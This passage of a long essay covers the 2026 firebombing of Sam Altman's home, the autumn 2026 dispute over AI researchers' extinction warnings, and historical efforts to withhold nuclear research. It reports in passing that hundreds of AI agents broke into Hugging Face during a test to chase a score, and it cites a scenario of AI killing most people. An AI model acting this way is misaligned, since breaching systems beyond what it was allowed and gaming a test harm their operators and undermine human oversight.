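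Some reports went further than the prosecutors. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* said federal authorities were labelling the attack domestic terrorism. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, quotes the lead prosecutor as saying he would treat it that way "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama was trying to change public policy or coerce officials. The federal charges are for attempting to destroy property with explosives and for possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary bombs.

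*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a woman who they thought might be an accomplice, and who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to request a late checkout for him. In July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August, when a court would decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers were not seeking this at the time.

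### A second incident, and the suspect's messages to PauseAI

At 1:40 a.m. on the Sunday after the attack, a car drove past Altman's home for the second time and a passenger apparently fired a shot out of the window, according to a police report cited by The Decoder. Police traced the car, arrested two people and booked them for negligent discharge of a firearm, according to the Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack*. Negligent discharge means firing a gun carelessly, which does not imply that they were shooting at Altman or had any views on AI.

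The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* nevertheless counted the shot as a second attempt to target Altman and described a new wave of political violence. No motive is known, so the incident can't support a claim about the effect of AI warnings. That leaves Moreno-Gama's case as the main recent evidence.

The suspect's clearest link to organised campaigning was to PauseAI, a group that wants to stop companies developing the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, but had no role in the group. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

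Liron Shapira, a podcast host and PauseAI member, recalled Moreno-Gama writing something like "I might take matters into my own hands," though Shapira didn't remember the exact words. He said other members replied that this was not what they did. If he is right, the forum gave people a chance to argue with Moreno-Gama, but they didn't persuade him for good if the charges are true. Moreno-Gama wrote only 34 messages there in two years, which suggests little involvement, but he could have read far more.

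### The case for milder warnings

Altman responded with a blog post that included a photo of his family. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but urged people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". His request was about tone and conduct, so someone could follow it and still argue that OpenAI is endangering humanity.

Abrams (2026) made a fuller case that July in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, published on the website Tech Policy Press. She argues that people who think the world is about to end will tolerate more risk and support more extreme measures. She says that the Islamic State has used visions of the end times to create urgency and excuse brutality, and that some white supremacists attack power grids and other infrastructure to hasten a collapse they expect anyway. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", justified nearly 20 years of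 bombings as a way to save humanity from industrial technology. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it. But none of those deaths occurred in an attack on an AI company.

Abrams blames company leaders as much as campaigners. Her examples include Anthropic's warning about "humans losing control over AI systems", Elon Musk's claim that AI is a "fundamental existential risk", and Altman's Senate testimony that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". This makes her article more balanced than most complaints about AI warnings, and it complicates Altman's appeal for calm. But Altman's statement to the Senate was cautious. If it is too alarming, so is almost any honest statement about a serious risk, including the franker warnings that AI researchers gave that autumn.

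She wants companies to be transparent about risk and to base what they say on "facts and not fear". That is good advice for people who exaggerate, but it is less useful to someone who has looked at the facts and found them frightening.

A 2022 poll she cites also suggests that apocalyptic belief rarely leads to violence. Nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be roughly 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone. This doesn't refute her argument, because she claims only that a few people will act, and a few people can do a lot of damage. But the belief alone explains very little about who becomes violent.

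The Dossier blames the movement's ideas more directly. It argues that someone who truly believes AI will kill everyone has no good reason to stop at essays and petitions, particularly a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences. If lawful campaigning fails, it says, the belief places "no logical ceiling on justified action". The article accepts that the movement sincerely condemned the attack, but says its leaders have never explained what followers should do if democracy proves too slow.

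### Why belief in a catastrophe does not justify an attack

PauseAI said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI. Stop AI, a protest group, said it "seeks to protect human life". These statements reject violence on principle. Many people who fear extinction from AI are not utilitarians and don't accept that a good enough outcome can justify murder.

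The Dossier's argument fails even for a strict utilitarian, because the size of the danger counts in favour of an attack only if the attack would reduce that danger. Killing one executive would leave his company, its computers and its competitors in place. It would also associate worries about AI with terrorism and make officials less willing to meet campaigners. If this made extinction more likely, a utilitarian who thought extinction terrible would have more reason to oppose the attack. The reaction in April fits this prediction. Shapira said the investor Marc Andreessen was among those who quickly treated the suspect's PauseAI messages as confirmation of what they already thought.

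This answer depends on a judgement about what violence achieves, and a desperate or psychotic person may judge badly. The critics are right that campaigners can't guarantee how every listener will reason, but neither can people who argue that abortion is murder or that climate change will kill millions. In 2009 an anti-abortion extremist murdered George Tiller, a doctor in Kansas who performed late abortions. The murder gave opponents of abortion reason to condemn violence loudly, but it had no bearing on whether they were right about abortion.

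Likewise, if someone believes that extinction from AI is a serious possibility but softens the warning because a stranger might misuse it, everyone else gets a less accurate picture of the risk.

### Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes on data centres

Critics looking for a direct incitement usually cite Yudkowsky's "Shut it All Down" essay, published in *Time* in March 2023. He proposed that governments end all large training runs, limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and enforce the limits through international agreements. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

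After the attack on Altman's home, Shapira offered to debate people who considered Yudkowsky's article a call for violence. Steven Balik, a short seller who writes about technology, said that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff". In Shapira's *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, the engineer John Alioto called the article violent rhetoric that had helped create the moment, although he said it made no sense to hold Shapira responsible for other people's crimes. Shapira replied that every enforceable law or treaty relies on force as a last resort. He read Yudkowsky as describing what would happen to a country that broke the rules, and said nobody would be hurt if every country kept them.

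Alioto objected that Shapira was misstating the proposal, and the article supports him on one important point. Yudkowsky was willing to bomb a country that had not signed the agreement and so would not have broken any promise. The closest precedent is a preventive attack such as Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which the UN Security Council condemned. A reader can reasonably find the proposal reckless, especially if they think extinction is unlikely.

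Even so, Yudkowsky was asking governments to use military force under a stated policy, not asking readers to do anything violent. People who argue for a no-fly zone or for strikes on a nuclear programme make the same kind of proposal, and few would say that they are inviting private citizens to bomb anyone. The criminal complaint also gives no sign that Moreno-Gama was acting on the article, since it mentions neither Yudkowsky nor data centres.

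Shapira and Alioto also discussed whether Yudkowsky should have written "strong deterrent" instead of mentioning airstrikes. In a note he later attached to the essay, Yudkowsky defended his bluntness, citing George Orwell's complaint that euphemisms win support for brutal policies by hiding what they involve. This is a good reason to keep the word "airstrikes", because a milder phrase would have upset fewer people but made it harder for readers to see that they were being asked to risk a war.

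### Research on rhetoric and violence

Abrams cites no experiment on whether warnings about AI increase support for violence. The best-known studies of rhetoric and violence are about other subjects, but they help distinguish the effect of an alarming claim from the effect of violent phrasing or an explicit order.

For *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed some Americans political messages containing mild violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, and showed others the same messages in neutral language. The metaphors increased support for violence against political leaders among people who were already aggressive in everyday life, especially young adults. This fits the fear that rhetoric affects a small, susceptible group. Because Kalmoe changed only the metaphors, his findings are a reason to avoid talk of "war" on AI companies, but they provide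 little evidence about the effect of calmly stating that extinction is possible.

The evidence on explicit calls to kill is stronger. David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) examined a radio station that urged Rwandans to attack the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so he could compare similar places with and without reception. He attributed about 10% of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. This shows that words can move many people to kill. But the station was encouraging murder during a state-organised massacre, with militias ready to join in, which is very different from a researcher telling a newspaper that AI might cause extinction.

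Surveys can also exaggerate how many people support violence. Sean Westwood and colleagues ran four survey experiments with 4,904 Americans for *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022) and found that careless answers and vague questions had inflated earlier figures. The median estimate of support for partisan violence was 18.5% in earlier work and 2.9% once they corrected for these problems.

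Such a low figure makes the effect of AI warnings hard to measure. Suppose 3% of people support attacks on AI executives, and reading about extinction raises this to 4%. An experiment would need about 5,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total is more than twice the size of the largest of the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. Even then, the experiment would measure only what people say, and someone who expresses support for violence in a survey is still extremely unlikely to commit any.

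Defenders of open warnings predict that people who can pursue a worry through politics are less likely to turn to violence. *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (2011), by Nicole Tausch and colleagues, offers some support for this. They surveyed 332 people about student protests in Germany, 156 Muslims in India about their group's disadvantages, and 466 Muslims in Britain about British foreign policy. People who thought collective action could work were more willing to join ordinary protests and less willing to support extreme action, which for some groups included violence. Contempt for opponents predicted support for extreme action, while anger mostly predicted ordinary protest.

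These were surveys, so they can't establish that hope prevents violence, and some other trait may explain both hope and nonviolence. If the pattern carries over to AI, the most dangerous message would be that extinction is coming and nothing lawful can stop it. Campaigners could reduce the risk of violence without changing their estimate of the danger from AI by telling people what they can usefully do, such as contacting a legislator. A taboo on the subject would increase the risk of violence, because frightened people would see fewer signs that anyone in politics shared their concern.

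Critics also need to be careful about calling a movement violent. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (2022), Joseph Mernyk and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated the other side's support for violence. In one experiment, giving people the real figures reduced their own support for violence by 34%. AI campaigners and their critics are not political parties, but the finding suggests that treating one suspect as typical of everyone who fears extinction could make some people on both sides more accepting of violence.

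### The US law on incitement

Mill made an exception for words that set an angry mob on a corn dealer, and US law makes a similar one. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a filmed rally about possible "revengeance" against the government. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if it proves that the speaker intended to cause "imminent lawless action" and that the speech was likely to produce it.

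Imminence is a strict requirement. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), a protester shouted that the crowd would take the street "later" as police cleared it during an anti-war demonstration. The Court held that this was at most a call for illegal action at some indefinite time, which was too vague to punish.

The statement "There is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone" is a prediction, possibly a bad one, and contains no call to break the law. It would remain protected speech even if it frightened a listener who then attacked someone, because the speaker had not directed the words at producing an attack.

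The statement "Governments should ban superintelligence by treaty and bomb any data centre that breaks the ban" advocates force, but as a policy for states to adopt through diplomacy, which would take months or years. It is therefore far from inciting imminent lawless action by the audience. Yudkowsky's article is protected for the same reason, even if the strikes he proposed would violate international law.

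If someone tells an angry crowd holding petrol outside a named executive's home to burn it down now, a court could punish the speaker even if nobody obeys. The speaker intends an imminent crime that the crowd is likely to commit. If the same person wrote in an essay that someone ought to burn the house down one day, *Brandenburg* would probably protect the essay from an incitement charge, because nothing is imminent. Other laws might still apply, since the government can punish genuine threats and prosecute someone who seriously asks another person to commit a specific crime.

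These limits apply to the government, and private groups can be stricter. A forum for people worried about AI can delete a message that hints at violence long before a prosecutor could act on it. Discord banned Moreno-Gama for "off-platform behavior" after his arrest. Removing calls to attack people still leaves everyone free to discuss how likely extinction is and what governments should do about it.

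## The dispute over AI researchers' extinction warnings in autumn 2026

Five months after the attack on Altman's home, warnings of extinction had become blunter, and more of them came from inside AI companies. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI companies were endangering everyone. Critics replied that such warnings were advertising or guesswork, or that they did more harm than good. A few critics wanted the warnings to stop, but most asked for better evidence or for other people to be heard.

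### The warnings and the response

Coxon had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. In the post, which Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes at length, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" and urged researchers at the companies to demand different conditions.

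According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he also wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is over. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express their fear in private.

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reported that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making a superintelligence act as people intend. He later added that the risk from present models was low. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that the 10% was his personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate.

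Prospect noted that people had been giving such warnings for years. The warnings got more attention this time largely because hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, which made a loss of control easier to imagine. Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

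In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence that month. The website Science and Culture reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman demanding answers about OpenAI's security lapses. The testing organisation METR testified to the Senate on 30 September about incidents involving AI agents, according to Shapira's notes to *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. The lapses and incidents had already happened, so Congress might have taken them up without Coxon.

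The warnings continued into November, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of systems able to improve themselves. He thought a good future was possible, but only if the whole industry changed course. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress could not wait until 2027 to act and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported.

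### Are the warnings marketing?

The computer scientist Cal Newport had attacked such warnings in June, three months before Coxon resigned. In a *New York Times* column and the blog post *Dear AI Companies*, he accused AI companies of "doom trolling". He was responding to an Anthropic report on the possibility of AI systems improving themselves beyond human control. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed.

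Newport argued that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their products might destroy humanity. If they do, in his view, they should stop building them and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

Coxon roughly met the standard in the first half of Newport's argument when he stopped building AI and urged others to reconsider. He left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Hubinger is a harder case because he stayed. But Newport leaves out people who think the technology is dangerous and that their rivals would build it less carefully. Coxon described the thinking at Anthropic this way, and although he considered it a terrible gamble, he did not call it insincere.

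The technology newsletter Big Technology disputed the charge that the warnings were marketing by pointing to the harm they did to the companies. Politicians were using them to call for hearings and for pauses on data centres, just as OpenAI and Anthropic needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. This is good evidence that the warnings did not help the companies that autumn. It is weaker evidence of what anyone intended, since marketing can fail. The argument also doesn't cover vaguer company statements about how powerful AI will become, which might attract investors without provoking a hearing. The technology critic Paris Marx questioned in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* whether the industry could be trusted to describe where its own technology was heading.

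Individual whistleblowers can gain too. Big Technology mentioned podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, but added that none of this makes the warnings wrong. The whistleblowers' opponents also have interests. *Will AI Kill You?*, by the journalist Jesse Singal, criticised a later column in which Newport contrasted the worried researchers with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run on, so Huang has more reason than almost anyone to oppose a slowdown. A speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they don't show whether it is true.

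Newport asked for silence only from companies. He wanted them to explain the benefits of their products, justify the costs and affirm that they did not intend to cause existential damage. Under this approach, a company that privately feared a catastrophe would keep that fear to itself. One of Newport's readers compared this to the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew their products were dangerous and hid it.

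The Ford example also supports disclosure. US law would require Ford to tell regulators and owners about trucks that might catch fire. It would also require Ford to fix them, which is the strongest part of Newport's case, because a company that warns of a disaster and carries on as before has not met its responsibilities. But if the company carries on without warning anyone, the public has less reason to make it stop.

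### Can anyone know the probability?

Big Technology was less sympathetic to Hubinger's number, calling the risk "completely unquantifiable" and arguing that a percentage makes a guess look like mathematics. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz made a similar argument in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), and said she thought such forecasts did more harm than good.

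Véliz pointed out how widely the forecasts vary. In 2023, nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study involving 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38%. Killing most people by 2200 is a broader event than killing everyone by 2100, but that difference hardly explains an 80-fold gap. Véliz concluded that forecasters are "clueless", though she also thought the superforecasters were probably closer to the truth. These views are hard to reconcile, because if forecasters are clueless, there is no reason to prefer the lower figure.

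An unknown probability is not necessarily a low one. Suppose someone thinks there is one chance in ten that Hubinger's 10% is right, and otherwise puts the risk at one in 10,000. Their overall estimate should be:

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.01% ≈ 1%

This person is 90% sure that Hubinger is wildly wrong and still ends up with a 1% chance of extinction. That is far too high to ignore under Price's principle that worse disasters need less proof. The one-in-ten weight is also a guess, and someone who gave Hubinger a one-in-a-million chance of being right would get a much lower answer. But they would need a reason for that confidence, and "nobody can know" isn't one. Big Technology accepted that it would be unwise to discount the fears completely.

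In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the engineer Jake Gold came closer to proposing a taboo. He argued that journalists who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate, although no one has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He objected only to the numbers, so people could do as he asked and still say they were afraid. Bryan Cantrill, another engineer, went further in a post that Gold recommended, calling it irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear. The commentator Jay Richards, quoted in Science and Culture, advised people to take "no one" seriously who claims to calculate the odds of extinction from AI. If everyone followed that advice, it would work as a taboo, because anyone who gave an honest number would lose standing for it.

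Vague words also cause problems. In 1951 US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. When a warning includes a number, critics at least know what they are disagreeing with. A better answer to Gold's worry is to ask people to explain where their numbers come from. He has a good case on that point against Hubinger, whose widely quoted post gave a figure without a calculation.

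### Who counts as an expert

The science writer Philip Ball was more troubled by how readily journalists believed the researchers. He wrote in *Prospect* that when Hinton endorsed the 10% figure on *Newsnight*, the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball argued that AI companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, so journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best. Emily Bender, the linguist who had called rogue AI a fantasy in 2023, complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She said the media ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box", and she wanted it to hear from people with many other kinds of expertise.

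This is a fair complaint about Coxon's coverage. He was well placed to report what his colleagues feared, but whether AI could kill everyone also depends on biology, economics, military security and politics, and training language models gives nobody special knowledge of those subjects. Outside experts can miss the point too. Ball spent some time on whether AI is conscious, but the argument that AI could cause extinction doesn't require it to be. The AIs that attacked Hugging Face did real damage in pursuit of a test score, whether or not they were conscious.

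Some people who want AI stopped share Ball's complaint. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of Wang's November essay but noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately, and thought public debate should no longer take "its cues from the AI industry". In *The Luxury of Discussion*, Isackson (2026) asked whether a debate can be called open when AI companies have so much financial power.

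None of them asked insiders to be quiet. Airtime is limited, so giving more of it to other people would leave somewhat less for AI researchers, but editors can do that without declaring anything off-limits. The news site Zeteo published Marx's sceptical essay the day after one by Nate Soares arguing that the threat was real, and the BBC broadcast a debate between Soares and the commentator Stephanie Hare.

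Others attacked Coxon's credibility. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of extinction warnings, reported that people had made false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and that a thread had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also rejected the description of Coxon as an entry-level employee, because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Such attacks can discourage other employees from speaking, even those not bound by an exit agreement.

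### Did the warnings make things worse?

Marcus defended Coxon's right to a fair hearing, but thought that constant talk about the end of the world "has made the situation worse". He made the case more fully in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, arguing that people who wanted to slow AI down had sped it up. Their claims that language models would soon transform the world, he wrote, gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded officials in Washington that the technology was vital to the nation's survival.

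Marcus's main example was a dispute between Dario Amodei and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Amodei had refused to let Anthropic's AI be used for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control. Hegseth turned to Altman, who signed what Marcus called a "weak, loophole-laden contract". Marcus feared that the military would use unreliable AI in war, causing many unnecessary deaths.

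This resembles *Nature*'s argument in 2023 that doomsday talk would push governments into a race, and it needs the same kind of evidence. Marcus wrote only that hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive. Officials could also see for themselves what the systems did. Marcus thinks the damage came from the idea that human-level AI is close, but companies also use that idea to attract investors, often without mentioning extinction, so Hegseth would still have heard it if everyone worried about extinction had kept quiet.

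Marcus has a better case against those who responded to their fears of AI by building it themselves. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which has always presented itself as unusually concerned with safety and is now one of the companies Coxon accuses of racing. But the founders could have warned about AI without starting a company.

Despite his harsh language, Marcus was mostly asking for accuracy. He said the prediction of extinction by 2030 was wrong, and he liked Coxon's thread because it revealed what people at the two companies were thinking. He also praised more concrete steps, including Blumenthal's letter and Protect Democracy's lawsuit demanding more openness about how the federal government evaluates AI.

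### What the public thought before and after September

If the warnings were meant to advertise AI, polls give little sign that they worked. Reuters and Ipsos were among the few pollsters to ask the same question before and after Coxon resigned. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so a change of three points could easily be chance. Only 11% saw the effect as positive, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, against 13% who thought it would be bad.

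Over a longer period, concern rose more, but only among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By autumn 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured his supporters. Much else happened in those three years, so the change can't be attributed to Coxon and Hubinger.

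Other polls from mid-September, when the warnings were in the news, have no earlier figures for comparison. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that in a Public First survey for Politico, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% wanted a pause. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reported that between 45% and 51% supported a pause in each of the six countries the survey covered, including Britain, Germany and France.

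CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using AI to harm others. They wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. These findings, like Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, give little support to the distraction hypothesis, since more than a week of news about extinction had not displaced the fear of misuse.

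### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

One of the autumn's most detailed arguments was between Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*. Pinker had doubted predictions of AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, while Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at about 20%. Frustrated by Pinker's posts, Alexander challenged him on social media to a public debate with money at stake. In September, Pinker declined in an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and offered written arguments instead. Alexander answered them on his blog, and Pinker replied at much greater length on 23 November.

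According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker conceded in his first letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wanted careful safety engineering with independent oversight. But he thought that stories of doom did nothing to help with these dangers, and argued that they were based on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. A favourite example of such stories is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips.

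Pinker also argued that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. He thought any intelligent system would be good at some problems and bad at others, and could learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if intelligence is hard to define. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores across very different tests. He also mentioned a spoof paper claiming that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

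Alexander made the stronger case in this part of the argument. He conceded that today's systems are much better at some things than others and that progress will level off eventually, but he saw no reason to expect it to stop just short of human ability. However, his evidence that general ability exists and is rising doesn't answer Pinker's point about observation and experiment, because a very intelligent system might still have to wait months for laboratory results. A high score on every test also doesn't show that a system would want to harm anyone.

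The accusations about character added much less. Alexander agreed with Pinker that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one anyway because he considered Pinker's public writing "dishonorable" and would have enjoyed watching him squirm. Pinker had done something similar in remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He accused people worried about AI of reasoning through long chains of dubious assumptions, which is a real objection because every doubtful step makes the conclusion less likely. But he also made what Singal calls the "weirdo argument", holding it against them that many belonged to the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which has no bearing on whether they are right.

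Alexander's criticism of Pinker's record was more useful than his attack on Pinker's honour. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that language models could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered the trophy question easily. A failed prediction is evidence about the reasoning behind it, so it is fair to bring it up even when it is embarrassing.

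In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker turned to Alexander's predictions. He opened with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and remarked that 2027, the year its writers had considered most likely, was about six weeks away. The remark is a little unfair, since 2027 was their most likely date for human-level AI, and the passage sets the killing in mid-2030.

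## Withheld technical detail in nuclear physics, bird flu research and GPT-2

People can often warn of a danger without explaining how to bring it about. For example, nobody could make a biological weapon by reading the passage of *AI 2027* that Pinker quoted. Physicists, virologists and AI researchers have tried to withhold technical details they feared others would misuse, with mixed success.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

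In 1935, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous nuclear results only with one another, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). His British colleagues found scientific secrecy repugnant. They also thought, correctly at the time, that his ideas for a nuclear chain reaction were unworkable.

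In January 1939 Szilard learned that scientists in Europe had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought the cautious course was to play down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it was to prepare for it.

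Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

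Szilard's friends now asked Joliot to hold back his future results. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a laboratory in Washington joined, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

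Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, he might lose funding for research on nuclear power. A press release had also wrongly reported that Americans had announced his team's discovery, so it no longer seemed to be secret. Columbia then gave up on secrecy and published. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

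The physicists succeeded a year later, when Germany was overrunning France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The committee circulated sensitive papers among a few researchers and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks, and without government involvement, it controlled everything American scientists published on fission, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

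The results that American physicists withheld included Fermi's measurement showing that carbon would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and switched to a material they could never obtain enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative, since the German project had other problems, but it is still the best case for secrecy among these examples. The secrecy also hurt the British, whose scientists continued to think carbon unpromising.

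Withholding research can reveal that it is important. David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one.

Grace has suggested a similar arrangement for AI, in which a journal would verify results and record who had them first without releasing the details. She was unsure whether the physicists ever compensated people for not publishing. Szilard proposed extra pay for young physicists who had not yet built a reputation, but the government committee he approached left the matter to the scientists. An AI version would have to cover people who mostly work for competing companies, and far more of them than worked in the few laboratories that could study fission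 in 1939.

### The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article, 1979

Breit's committee relied on scientists' consent. Forty years later, the US government sought a court order to stop technical detail from being published. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, had written an article for the monthly magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the information was still secret, because the Atomic Energy Act covers information about nuclear weapons design regardless of who works it out.

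The Progressive dates the first restraining order to 9 March 1979. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Judge Robert Warren then issued one of the few injunctions against publication that a US court has imposed on the press. Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship* quotes his reasoning that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", after which nobody would have a right to publish anything. Warren's reasoning resembles Price's argument that worse disasters need less proof, though Price used it to defend discussion.

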